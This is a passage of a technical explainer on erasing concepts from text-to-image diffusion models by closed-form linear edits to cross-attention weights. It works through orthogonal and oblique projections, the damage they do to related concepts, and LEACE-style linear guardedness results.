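# Erasing a concept from a generative model by linear algebra: closed-form edits and their effect on other concepts

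## What is edited when a concept is erased without training?

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, the prompt. Concept erasure means changing such a model so that it stops producing one chosen thing, the target concept, but still produces everything else as before. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025), a survey of the field, defines a concept as any meaningful unit that the model can render, such as an object (the Eiffel Tower), a painter's style, an abstract notion (freedom) or a sensitive category (nudity). The survey distinguishes erasure from machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training examples, while erasure concerns what the model can output, whichever images it learned from.

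People want to erase concepts from image models because the models learn from huge collections of captioned pictures scraped from the web. According to *VisualErase* (2026), these collections remain difficult to filter exhaustively, and the resulting models can reproduce copyrighted styles, recognisable people and explicit content. Retraining on cleaner data is expensive, and *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) points out that removing toxic material can introduce new biases. A filter on the finished images is cheap, but anyone who has the code and weights can switch it off.

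Gandikota and colleagues handle several of these problems with a single formula. To erase the style of the artist Kelly McKernan, they change the model so that the artist's name has the effect that the word "art" had before. "Art" is the anchor, the harmless concept to which the edit redirects the target. For nudity, the anchor is the empty prompt. The same method can erase a celebrity's likeness by targeting the celebrity's name. To reduce bias in images of doctors, the edit keeps the concept "doctor" and adds multiples of attribute vectors to it until the images show a chosen mix of people. Such bias can be large. When Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, prompted the openly released model Stable Diffusion for "A photo of a CEO", 4% of the images contained female figures.

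### The two goals

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, state the task as two inequalities. Write $p_{\theta_0}(x \mid c)$ for the probability that the original model produces image $x$ from prompt $c$, and $p_\theta(x \mid c)$ for the same probability after the edit. The erasure goal is that, for every prompt $c$ in a set of target prompts,

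$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}[x \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{target}}] \le \delta,$$

where $\mathcal{X}_{\text{target}}$ is the set of unwanted images. With $\delta = 0.02$, an edited model may still produce two golf balls per hundred images when users ask for golf balls. The preservation goal is that, for every prompt $c$ in a set to be preserved,

$$D\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid c)\big) \le \varepsilon,$$

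where $D$ is some measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie. Either goal is trivial alone. A model that returns a grey square for every prompt meets the erasure goal, and the untouched model meets the preservation goal with $\varepsilon = 0$.

Someone has to decide what belongs in both sets. Ideally the preservation set would contain every prompt that does not concern the target, but in practice an editor supplies a finite list. Concepts on the list are preserved concepts. A concept that is neither a target nor on the list is an unlisted concept, and the inequalities do not limit what happens to it. A prompt that evokes the target without naming it may also fall outside both sets. There must also be a way to decide which images are unwanted. Zhang and colleagues used a standard image classifier, which recognised the golf ball in 99% of the unedited model's golf-ball images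 but the tench, a fish, in only 73% of its tench images. They also treated "cassette player" and "tape player" as one category because the model's pictures did not distinguish between them.

### From prompt to image

Given the prompt "a golf ball on grass", the software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It adds a start marker at the front and fills the remaining positions, up to a fixed length, with end markers. A text encoder, usually a network called CLIP, then turns each token into an embedding $c_i$, a vector of several hundred numbers. In CLIP, a token's embedding also depends on the tokens before it, so the embedding of "ball" reflects the word "golf". The same word therefore has different embeddings in different prompts, and choosing a vector to represent a concept is a separate problem.

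*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes an image generator that starts with noise in a small compressed array, the latent, rather than in the full grid of pixels. A denoising network, the U-Net, predicts the noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps, and a decoder converts the final latent into an image.

Text enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. Each layer holds a key matrix $W_k$ and a value matrix $W_v$, which turn every token's embedding into a key and a value:

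$$k_i = W_k c_i, \qquad v_i = W_v c_i.$$

Each location in the half-finished picture supplies a third vector, the query $q$. The layer compares the query with every key, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o = \sum_i a_i v_i,$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. With two tokens whose scaled scores are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the location receives $0.88\,v_1 + 0.12\,v_2$. Keys mostly determine where something appears and values what it looks like, a division of labour on which Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*, build their method AdaVD.

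One more operation matters for any edit. At every step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt ($\epsilon_c$) and once with an empty prompt ($\epsilon_u$). As Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, set out, the sampler then uses

$$\epsilon_u + s(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_u), \qquad s \ge 1,$$

which exaggerates the prompt's influence. If an edit alters $\epsilon_c$ and leaves $\epsilon_u$ alone, the factor $s$ multiplies the alteration. This helps erasure, and it also magnifies any accidental change to a concept that should have stayed the same.

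Orgad and colleagues edited the key and value matrices because keys and values depend only on the text. They are the same at every denoising step and for every intermediate picture, so one edit applies throughout. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, these matrices are in 16 layers and make up 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters. The edit took about 0.4 seconds on one consumer graphics card. The matrices are also linear maps, meaning that $W(a+b) = Wa + Wb$, so an editor can specify the output each embedding should have and compute a suitable $W$ in closed form, usually with a least-squares formula.

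The rest of the path to the image, including the conversion of scores into weights, is nonlinear, and so is the U-Net as a whole. Algebra can therefore be used to prove statements about $Wc$, but whether an edit meets the tolerances $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ has to be tested by experiment.

Researchers edit different layers in newer models. For FLUX, a more recent image model, Zhang and colleagues apply the same kind of formula to embedding layers and leave the attention blocks unchanged. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, observe that FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Infinity all pass every prompt through a narrow layer between the text encoder and the image network. They replace that layer with a trained substitute, so their method is not training-free.

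### The linear algebra

The formulas in this field use a small vocabulary. Two-dimensional examples are enough to show it.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | An ordered list of numbers, with a length and a direction | $(3,4)$ has length $\sqrt{9+16}=5$ |
| Inner product | The sum of the products of matching entries | $(1,0)\cdot(3,4)=3$ |
| Cosine | The inner product divided by both lengths: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle | $3/(1\times5)=0.6$ |
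| Span | Every vector obtainable by scaling and adding the given ones | The span of $(1,0)$ is all vectors $(a,0)$ |
| Rank | The number of independent directions among a matrix's outputs | The matrix with rows $(2,-1)$ and $(6,-3)$ has rank 1: all its outputs are multiples of $(1,3)$ |
| Null space | The inputs that a matrix sends to zero | The same matrix sends $(1,2)$ to $(0,0)$ |
| Projection | A map that keeps a vector's part in one subspace and discards the rest | Removing the direction $(1,0)$ from $(3,4)$ leaves $(0,4)$ |

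The example in the last row is an orthogonal projection. For a unit vector $u$, the matrix is $P = I - uu^\top$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so $Px = x - (u\cdot x)\,u$. The amount removed from $x$ depends only on its inner product with $u$, even if the model also used the removed component for something else.

The edited matrix is $W = W_0 + \Delta W$, where $W_0$ is the original matrix. If $\Delta W c = 0$, then $c$ is in the null space of $\Delta W$ and the embedding gives exactly the same output as before. When $\Delta W$ is the matrix from the table, its null space contains only the multiples of $(1,2)$. A null-space constraint requires every preserved embedding to be in the null space of $\Delta W$.

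### Is a concept a direction?

All these tools assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, or a subspace of a few dimensions, that an edit can isolate. The idea goes back to word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus that for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as though one direction represented sex.

*Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023) defines this idea formally. It treats a prompt as a probability distribution over the values of each concept, because a prompt such as "a person" leaves sex open. Two concepts $Z$ and $W$ are composable if, when their distributions are independent, the prompt's representation is a sum, $\text{Rep}(Q_Z Q_W) = \text{Rep}_Z(Q_Z) + \text{Rep}_W(Q_W)$, with each term in its own fixed subspace. Changing a portrait's style then changes its representation only within the style subspace.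 Under the paper's assumptions, a concept with $L$ possible values needs at most $L-1$ dimensions, so a two-valued concept needs one. If style splits into independent components, their dimensions add. Three components with five values each give 125 styles but need at most 12 dimensions, while 125 unrelated styles could need 124.

The proofs require that the visible effect of one concept does not depend on the value of the other. Sex and species break this condition, because male deer have antlers and men do not, and the method failed when Wang and colleagues tried that pair. Their theorem also concerns the score, a function that describes how to change an image to make it more probable given the prompt, whereas the edits described here change the key and value matrices, which act on text embeddings. Wang and colleagues warn that their dimension counts may not hold for other representations.

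In a small experiment in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed the key and value matrices and compared the model's pictures of a cat. Halving all the entries hardly changed the pictures. A small rotation shared by the whole layer turned the cat into something else, and rotating each column separately ruined image quality. They conclude that direction carries the meaning and length contributes little. This is weak evidence about erasure because the experiment covers only one concept. The shared rotation also changes the output for every prompt, so it cannot show that "cat" has a direction separable from that of "dog".

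A linear classifier may tell two classes apart even when no consistent direction leads from one to the other. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes this distinction, treating separability as well established for many modern models and the existence of consistent directions as a separate question. According to *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), many concepts do not vary linearly inside image models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that claims of linearity have a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. It therefore seems safest to treat "the direction of a concept" as an approximation that may be good for "golf ball" and poor for "nudity" at the same layer. If the approximation is poor, removing the direction leaves part of the concept behind.

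### Weights, activations and fitted erasers

The usual alternative to a closed-form edit is fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights by gradient steps until prompts for the target concept no longer produce it. Erased Stable Diffusion, the best-known example, steers the model away from its own predictions for the target. Each new target needs another optimisation run, which Wang and colleagues, who developed AdaVD, consider impractical for a platform where unwanted concepts appear unexpectedly. Zhang and colleagues timed iterative methods at minutes to hours and closed-form edits at a few seconds. Fine-tuning also tends to protect other concepts through penalties in the training objective. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) notes that these penalties encourage preservation but do not enforce it. Some closed-form edits also fail to enforce preservation.

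"Training-free" means only that no gradient training takes place. It covers three kinds of intervention, which differ in what they change.

The methods of Orgad, Gandikota, Zhang and Sun and their colleagues edit the model's stored weights. They compute new matrices from a handful of embeddings, without images, and save them in place of the old ones. Anyone who downloads the edited file gets the edited model. To undo the change, they need a copy of the original weights or some way around the edit.

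**Activations at generation time.** AdaVD leaves the weights alone and alters the values while the picture is forming. For each token except the start marker, it replaces the value $v$ by

$$v - \frac{v_t \cdot v}{v_t \cdot v_t}\, v_t,$$

where $v_t$ is the target's value vector. Kumar and colleagues object to interventions of this type that a user who holds the model can simply delete the extra step. The boundary with weight editing is thinner than the objection suggests, since $P(W_v c) = (P W_v)c$: anyone can multiply a fixed projection into the value matrix once and save the result. The full version of AdaVD does not allow this. It scales the correction according to the cosine between the token's value and the target's, so that loosely related tokens lose less, and no single matrix reproduces a correction that varies with the prompt in this way.

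**Representations fitted from labelled data.** *LEACE* (2023) describes a method that starts from representation vectors labelled for the concept. It uses their means and covariances to compute a map that can also be applied to new, unlabelled vectors. The map achieves linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor can use the mapped vectors to predict the label better than a constant guess. Of all the affine maps (linear plus a constant) that achieve this, it changes the vectors least on average. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that, for a label with two values, the map removes at most one direction in the space obtained by rescaling the data to even out its spread. The guarantee applies to predictors that take the vectors as input, and it doesn't limit which pictures a generator would make from them.

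## What happens to similar concepts when one direction is projected out?

The simplest way to erase a concept by algebra is to delete its direction from every embedding. A concept that points partly the same way then loses part of its own vector, and three dimensions are enough to calculate how much. Let the target concept, the preserved concept and the anchor have the embeddings

$$c=(0.8,\,0.6,\,0),\qquad p=(1,\,0,\,0),\qquad a=(0,\,0,\,1),$$

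and let the original weight matrix be the identity, so that before the edit every embedding passes through the layer unchanged. All three vectors have length 1. The cosine between the target and the preserved concept is $c\cdot p=0.8$, an angle of about 37 degrees, and the anchor is at right angles to both. As an example of such a pair, Saha and colleagues mention edits that remove "garbage truck" and suppress "tow truck" along with it. The value 0.8 is a convenient number, not a measurement of those two phrases.

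### Deleting the whole direction

The orthogonal projection for the unit vector $c$ subtracts $(c\cdot x)\,c$ from every vector $x$. What remains is at right angles to $c$, because $c\cdot c=1$ and so $c\cdot\big(x-(c\cdot x)c\big)=0$. As a matrix, the projection is

$$P = I-cc^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0.36&-0.48&0\\-0.48&0.64&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The target goes to zero and the anchor stays where it was. The preserved concept becomes

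$$Pp = p-0.8\,c=(0.36,\,-0.48,\,0),$$

which has length 0.6. It has also turned: the cosine between $p$ and $Pp$ is 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees. The turn may well matter more than the lost length, if the cat experiment by Sun and colleagues is any guide.

If the target and preserved concepts are unit vectors with cosine $\rho$, projecting out the target leaves the preserved concept $p$ with length $\lVert Pp\rVert=\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, by the Pythagorean theorem. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) derive this formula in *Hidden, Not Deleted* and point out that it describes a vector inside the network, not the error in the network's output. Because $\rho$ is squared, a concept with cosine $-\rho$ loses as much length as one with cosine $\rho$. At $\rho=-1$ the two concepts point in opposite directions along the same axis, so projecting out the target removes both.

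### Keeping the neighbour fixed

An editor might instead insist on both results at once, a map $Q$ with $Qc=0$ and $Qp=p$. In the example these two demands determine almost everything. The vector $(0,1,0)$ equals $(c-0.8\,p)/0.6$, so any linear $Q$ that meets them must send it to $-\tfrac{0.8}{0.6}\,p=(-1.33,\,0,\,0)$. Only the treatment of the anchor remains open, and the natural choice is to leave it alone:

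$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1.33&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is an oblique projection. To write it for any pair of unit vectors, let $c_\perp=c-\rho p$ be the part of the target that the preserved concept does not share. Then

$$Qx=x-\frac{c_\perp\cdot x}{c_\perp\cdot c}\;c.$$

Both projections subtract a multiple of $c$. The orthogonal projection computes that multiple from the inner product with $c$, which is 0.8 for the preserved concept $p$. The oblique projection uses the inner product with $c_\perp$ instead, which is zero for $p$, so it leaves $p$ unchanged.

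The oblique projection can distort concepts that are not on the list to preserve. For example, an unlisted concept with the embedding $s=(0.6,\,-0.8,\,0)$ is at right angles to the target, so the orthogonal projection leaves it unchanged. The oblique projection sends it to $(1.67,\,0,\,0)$, which is two thirds longer and points exactly along the preserved concept.

No better choice of $Q$ avoids this, as Samanta and colleagues prove. Write the preserved concept as

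$$p=\rho\,c+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;s,$$

where $s$ is a unit vector at right angles to $c$. Applying $Q$ to both sides and using $Qc=0$ gives $Qp=\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;Qs$. If $Qp=p$ as well, then $Qs=p/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Since $s$ has length 1, the largest factor by which $Q$ stretches any vector, its operator norm, satisfies

$$\lVert Q\rVert\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}.$$

Samanta and colleagues show that the matrix $p\,(p-\rho c)^\top/(1-\rho^2)$ attains this bound, but it has rank 1 and would send the anchor to zero too. The oblique projection above has the same stretching factor and keeps the anchor.

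| Cosine $\rho$ | Length left to $p$ by the orthogonal projection | Angle through which $p$ turns | Smallest possible stretching factor if $p$ stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 6° | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 30° | 1.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 53° | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 64° | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 82° | 7.09 |

At $\rho=\pm1$ the demands contradict each other. If $c=p$, then $Qc=0$ and $Qp=p$ require one vector to go both to zero and to itself.

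The step $Qp=\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Qs$ requires only that $Q$ be linear and send the target to zero, so it also holds for the orthogonal projection. After any such edit, $p$ and $s$ point the same way, and an editor can choose only which of the two keeps its old direction. The orthogonal projection turns $p$ onto the line of $s$, and the oblique projection turns $s$ onto the line of $p$.

### When stretching does harm

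An oblique projection can greatly lengthen a vector, which an orthogonal projection never does. *Beyond Bandlimited Sampling* (2008), a work on signal processing, warns that algorithms built on oblique projections can therefore amplify noise. Text embeddings contain something like noise, because the same word has a slightly different embedding in every prompt. Suppose the preserved concept has the embedding $(1,\,0.1,\,0)$ in some prompt, rather than $(1,0,0)$. The oblique projection maps it to $(0.87,\,0,\,0)$, a displacement of 0.17. If the cosine between the target and the preserved concept were 0.99, the same deviation would produce a displacement of 0.71.

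These displacements are the original deviation of 0.1 multiplied by the stretching factor. *Sampling and Reconstruction in Different Subspaces by Using Oblique Projections* (Berger and Gröchenig, 2013) shows that, in general, an oblique projection moves a vector by at most the stretching factor times the vector's distance from the subspace that the projection keeps, and that no smaller bound holds. Preserving $p$ exactly therefore also limits how far vectors near $p$ move, but with a factor of 7 that limit grows quickly with distance from $p$.

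The factor is a worst case, however, and a map with a large worst case can do less damage on average. *LEACE* gives a small example. A label and the first coordinate of a point are each $+1$ or $-1$, independently, and the second coordinate is their sum, so the possible points are $(1,2)$, $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(-1,-2)$. An orthogonal projection that sets the second coordinate to zero removes the label and moves the points by a mean squared distance of 2. An oblique projection that replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first also removes the label, and its mean squared distance is only 1. This is true even though it stretches $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$, a factor of 1.41. How much an oblique projection disturbs a model depends on how often the model's embeddings lie in the stretched directions.

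What happens to similar concepts also depends on how the output is used afterwards. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that two projections which send the same directions to zero are interchangeable if someone then refits a linear classifier on the results without regularisation. This is because an invertible linear map converts one projection's output into the other's, and the refitted classifier absorbs that map. A closed-form edit to an image model leaves the later layers unchanged, so they don't correct for the choice of projection, and they receive $p$ either in its old direction or in a new one.

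Holstege and colleagues tested the difference on language models without refitting the final layer. Their method, SPLICE, is an oblique projection that removes the directions in which embeddings vary with an unwanted label and preserves those in which they vary with a wanted one. The unwanted label was how strongly a stereotype links a profession with men, as with "plumber", and the wanted label was factual gender, as in "waiter" and "waitress". In the unedited Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in the factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. An orthogonal projection called SAL lowered this multiplier to 5.9. LEACE, which is oblique but does not explicitly protect factual gender, lowered it to 12.1, and SPLICE raised it to 24.3. All three cut the stereotype multiplier from 3.6 to below 0.9.

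This is good evidence that the choice of projection matters in a frozen model. It is weaker evidence that holding a direction fixed preserves behaviour, since SPLICE exceeded the original value by half on this model and reached only 13.4 on Llama 3 8B, where the original was 19.0. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLICE can distort embeddings and sometimes fails in middle layers. The key and value matrices of an image model are more like middle layers than a final layer, because many nonlinear layers follow them.

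### Relaxing both demands

Few editors need either demand to hold exactly. Suppose that the edit may move the preserved concept by a distance of at most $\alpha$, may leave the target with a length of at most $\beta$, and may stretch no vector by more than a factor $K$. The same decomposition of $p$ gives

$$1-\alpha\;\le\;\lVert Qp\rVert\;\le\;|\rho|\,\lVert Qc\rVert+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\lVert Qs\rVert\;\le\;|\rho|\,\beta+K\sqrt{1-\rho^2},$$

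and rearranging it yields the approximate version of the bound by Samanta and colleagues:

$$\alpha+|\rho|\,\beta\;\ge\;1-K\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

With $\rho=0.8$ and no stretching allowed ($K=1$), the right-hand side is 0.4, so erasing the target completely must move the preserved concept by at least 0.4. The orthogonal projection moves it by 0.8, so it is not the best edit by this measure. A map that sends $c$ to zero, $p$ to $0.6\,p$ and $a$ to itself reaches the minimum. It shortens the preserved concept by 40% without changing its direction, but it sends the unlisted concept $s$ to exactly $p$.

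Tolerating small errors reduces the stretching required, but the factor stays high when the concepts nearly coincide. An allowed error of 0.1 on each side lowers it from 1.67 to 1.37 at $\rho=0.8$, and from 7.1 to 5.7 at $\rho=0.99$. At $\rho=\pm1$ the term with $K$ disappears and the condition becomes $\alpha+\beta\ge1$. Stretching can't help in that case, because whatever the edit removes from the target, it also removes from the preserved concept.

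### Several concepts at once

Someone editing a model usually wants to preserve several concepts and sometimes to erase more than one. Let $S$ be the span of the preserved embeddings and $T$ the span of the targets. If $S$ and $T$ share a nonzero vector, no linear map can preserve all of $S$ and erase all of $T$, because it would have to both keep and delete that vector. If they meet only at zero, a suitable map always exists. One can be built by extending bases of $S$ and $T$ to a basis of the whole space, then keeping the coordinates along $S$ and setting those along $T$ to zero. Berger and Gröchenig give the general statement, and Holstege and colleagues must assume the corresponding condition for their two labels. For a single target $c$, the condition is that $c$ lies outside $S$. Null-space weight updates also depend on this condition, as the derivation by Zhang and colleagues shows.

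The stretching bound carries over if we replace the angle between two vectors with the smallest angle $\theta$ between any direction in $S$ and any direction in $T$. The oblique projection onto $S$ that sends $T$ to zero has a stretching factor of exactly $1/\sin\theta$, a result that *On condition numbers of symmetric and nonsymmetric domain decomposition methods* (2019) uses in numerical analysis. In the original example, $\theta$ is 37 degrees and $1/\sin\theta$ is again 1.67.

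The cosines between the target and individual preserved concepts can badly understate how hard it is to erase the target while keeping the others. If we also preserve $r=(0,\,0.8,\,0.6)$, whose cosine with the target is only 0.48, the part of $c$ outside the span of $p$ and $r$ has length 0.36, so the stretching factor rises from 1.67 to 2.78. If the second preserved concept is $(0,1,0)$ instead, the target has cosine 0.8 with $p$ and 0.6 with $(0,1,0)$, so neither is a near-duplicate. But $c=0.8\,p+0.6\,(0,1,0)$, so any linear map that keeps both preserved concepts also keeps the target in full.

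Long preservation lists cause this stretching even when no preserved concept resembles the target. If $k$ preserved directions and the target point in random directions in $d$ dimensions, the preserved span contains on average a fraction $k/d$ of the target's squared length. With 600 preserved concepts in 800 dimensions, a quarter of the squared length lies outside the span, and the stretching factor is about 2. With 792 preserved concepts, the factor is about 10. With 800 independent preserved concepts, the span is the whole space, so the target cannot be erased exactly while all of them are preserved.

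### Where the damage can go

There is a way to hold the preserved concepts fixed without stretching anything, which is to delete less of the target. The edit removes only $c_\perp$, the part of the target outside the preserved span:

$$Rx=x-\frac{c_\perp\cdot x}{c_\perp\cdot c_\perp}\;c_\perp.$$

In the example, $c_\perp=(0,\,0.6,\,0)$, so $R$ sets the second coordinate to zero. The preserved concept does not change, and the target becomes $(0.8,\,0,\,0)$, which is $0.8\,p$. In general, the edited target has length $|\rho|$.

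PARSE, the method of Saha and colleagues, operates on value vectors. It collects one set of directions to erase and another to retain, subtracts from the erase directions any part that lies in the span of the retained directions, and projects out the rest. They present this as a correction to methods such as AdaVD, which build the projection from the erase directions alone and so can remove components that other concepts share. They define the retained set as every token in the text encoder's vocabulary that is not in the erase set. Read literally, this definition may leave nothing to erase, because a vocabulary has far more tokens than a value vector has entries, and nothing remains if the retained tokens span the whole space. A working version presumably has to use a smaller set of retained directions.

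*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* describes the same construction for a single target vector in a method called CARE. The construction preserves every vector in the retained span exactly, because $c_\perp$ is orthogonal to all of them and the inner product that sets the size of the correction is therefore zero. The main version of CARE gives less weight to directions in which the retained concepts vary strongly, instead of excluding them. This avoids a sharp cutoff between protected and unprotected directions but no longer preserves the retained concepts exactly.

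The table sets the three maps side by side in the example. All of them leave the anchor unchanged.

| Edit | Target $c$ | Preserved $p$ | Unlisted $s$, at right angles to $c$ | Largest stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all of $c$ at right angles ($P$) | $(0,0,0)$ | $(0.36,-0.48,0)$ | $(0.6,-0.8,0)$, unchanged | 1 |
| Delete $c$, hold $p$ fixed ($Q$) | $(0,0,0)$ | $(1,0,0)$, unchanged | $(1.67,0,0)$ | 1.67 |
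| Delete only the unshared part ($R$) | $(0.8,0,0)$ | $(1,0,0)$, unchanged | $(0.6,0,0)$ | 1 |

A linear edit therefore has to damage the target's neighbours, amplify other directions, or leave behind the part of the target that the neighbours share. Compromises between these are possible, but the bound with $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $K$ limits how good they can be. Leaving the shared part behind also moves $s$ by 0.8, even though $s$ had no component along the target, because the edit then deletes a different direction from the target's.

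The least bad option depends on what the shared part contains. If the target is a garbage truck and the remainder points towards "tow truck", a prompt for the target may produce a tow truck, which many editors would accept. If the target is a painter's style and the preserved list includes close imitators, the shared part may be the brushwork the editor meant to remove. Damaging the imitators might then be preferable to keeping that brushwork.

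### Why concepts overlap

None of this would matter if every concept had a direction at right angles to all the others. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ such directions, and a model that represents more concepts than that has to let some of them overlap, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. A short calculation shows how much overlap is unavoidable. Put the cosines between $n$ unit vectors into an $n\times n$ table. As a matrix it has rank at most $d$, and the ones on its diagonal add up to $n$. Its eigenvalues, of which at most $d$ differ from zero, also add up to $n$, so their squares add up to at least $n^2/d$. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared cosines. Subtracting the diagonal and averaging over the remaining entries gives

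$$\text{average of }\rho^2\;\ge\;\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}.$$

For 16 concepts in 4 dimensions, the average squared cosine is at least 0.2, which corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.45. For 10,000 concepts in 800 dimensions, the typical cosine can be as low as 0.03, in which case deleting one concept would shorten the other concepts' vectors by an average of less than 0.1%.

Crowding alone thus does little harm to any single concept in a wide layer. Concepts with meanings related to the target's are the ones at risk, because trained models do not spread concepts evenly. If a representation is roughly a sum of components, as Wang and colleagues assume in *Concept Algebra*, then two kinds of truck share most of their components and have a high cosine similarity. When an edit preserves many unrelated concepts, their weak overlaps with the target can still add up until little of the target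 lies outside their span.

Concepts that never occur together can also share a direction. Samanta and colleagues trained small autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input and reconstruct it. Two chosen features had almost opposite directions in 13 of 240 runs when they occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 when they never occurred together. Preventing the features from occurring together also made each one rarer, which may explain part of the increase. A network can work well with two features in opposite directions because a nonlinear step after the compressed layer can tell them apart by sign. But a linear edit to the compressed layer cannot remove one and keep the other.

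## What can a linear projection guarantee about labelled data?

The calculations so far began with a known vector for the target concept. An editor without such a vector can start from a collection of representations, each labelled by whether the target is present. Erasure then becomes a statistical claim. Let $X$ be a representation drawn at random from the collection and $Z$ its label. In an image model, $X$ could be the embedding of a prompt and $Z$ whether the prompt concerns golf balls. The editor wants a map that gives linear guardedness and otherwise changes $X$ as little as possible. Most of the research deals with language models and image classifiers, often with a person's sex as the label.

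### Removing one classifier at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which first trains a linear classifier to predict the label. For a label with two values, the classifier scores a vector $x$ by the inner product $w\cdot x$, so it uses only the component of $x$ along $w$. An orthogonal projection deletes that component, so the classifier can no longer predict the label. A new linear classifier can often still predict the label from what remains, so INLP trains another one, projects out its direction, and repeats until no linear classifier predicts the label better than guessing. The deleted directions are at right angles to one another, and each round lowers the rank of the data by at most one.

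Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on embeddings of the 7,500 most male-associated words, the 7,500 most female-associated words and 7,500 neutral words. Before the edit, a linear classifier separated male from female words perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions in the embedding space.

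That count says more about the procedure than about gender, as two dimensions are enough to show. Take two equally common classes with means $(0.5,\,0.5)$ and $(-0.5,\,-0.5)$, and let the data as a whole have the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The difference between the class means is $\delta=(1,1)$. A least-squares classifier relies more on the second coordinate, which varies less, and its direction is $w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta=(0.25,\,1)$. Projecting out $w$ moves the class means to $(0.35,\,-0.09)$ and $(-0.35,\,0.09)$. They still differ, so a second classifier can still distinguish the classes. Projecting out its direction as well maps every point to zero, so two rounds remove all the data. Projecting out $\delta$ alone would have made the means equal.

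*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested that single projection on gender in word embeddings. The projection hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words. INLP did better on one test, which measures stereotyped associations between words. *LEACE* compared methods for erasing 18 word classes, such as noun and verb, from the language model BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP lowered the rank by 360 and still left a linear classifier above chance, while LEACE lowered the rank by 17. Adding rounds does not help indefinitely, because each one shortens the vectors, which eventually shrink to zero, as *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes.

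### Why equal means are enough

The central theorem of *LEACE* explains why one projection can do the work of many. For labels with finitely many values, three conditions are equivalent:

- $X$ linearly guards $Z$: for every convex loss function, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant.
- Every class has the same mean, $\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=z]=\mathbb{E}[X]$.
- Every component of $X$ has zero covariance with the label.

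Suppose the label $Z$ is 0 or 1 and a linear predictor outputs $b+v\cdot x$. Under a convex loss, the predictor's average loss within a class is at least the loss of its average prediction for that class, $b+v\cdot\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=z]$. If the class means are equal, this average prediction is the same for both classes, so a constant predictor that always outputs it does at least as well as the linear predictor.

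For the converse, take the logistic loss. The best constant predictor assigns everyone the probability $p$. If no linear predictor improves on it, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the weights must be zero at that point. The derivative is $\mathbb{E}[(p-Z)X]$, so $\mathbb{E}[ZX]=p\,\mathbb{E}[X]$, and dividing by $p$ gives $\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=1]=\mathbb{E}[X]$. The link to covariance is a matter of definitions:

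$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)=p\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=1]-\mathbb{E}[X]\big)=p(1-p)\,\delta.$$

An affine map $x\mapsto Ax+b$ changes this covariance to $A\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)$, so it guards a two-valued label exactly when $A\delta=0$. Removing one direction is therefore always enough for such a label, even though successive classifiers might find more. With $k$ classes, the covariances span at most $k-1$ directions, which explains the 17 directions for BERT's 18 word classes.

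The restriction to convex losses matters because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose one class takes the value 1 nine times in ten and $-9$ otherwise, and the other takes $-1$ nine times in ten and 9 otherwise. Both means are zero, so the label is linearly guarded, yet guessing the class from the sign is right 90% of the time. Logistic regression would not find this rule, since its best fit is a constant. Ravfogel and colleagues had used a different requirement, defining guarding by accuracy.

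### The smallest change that equalises the means

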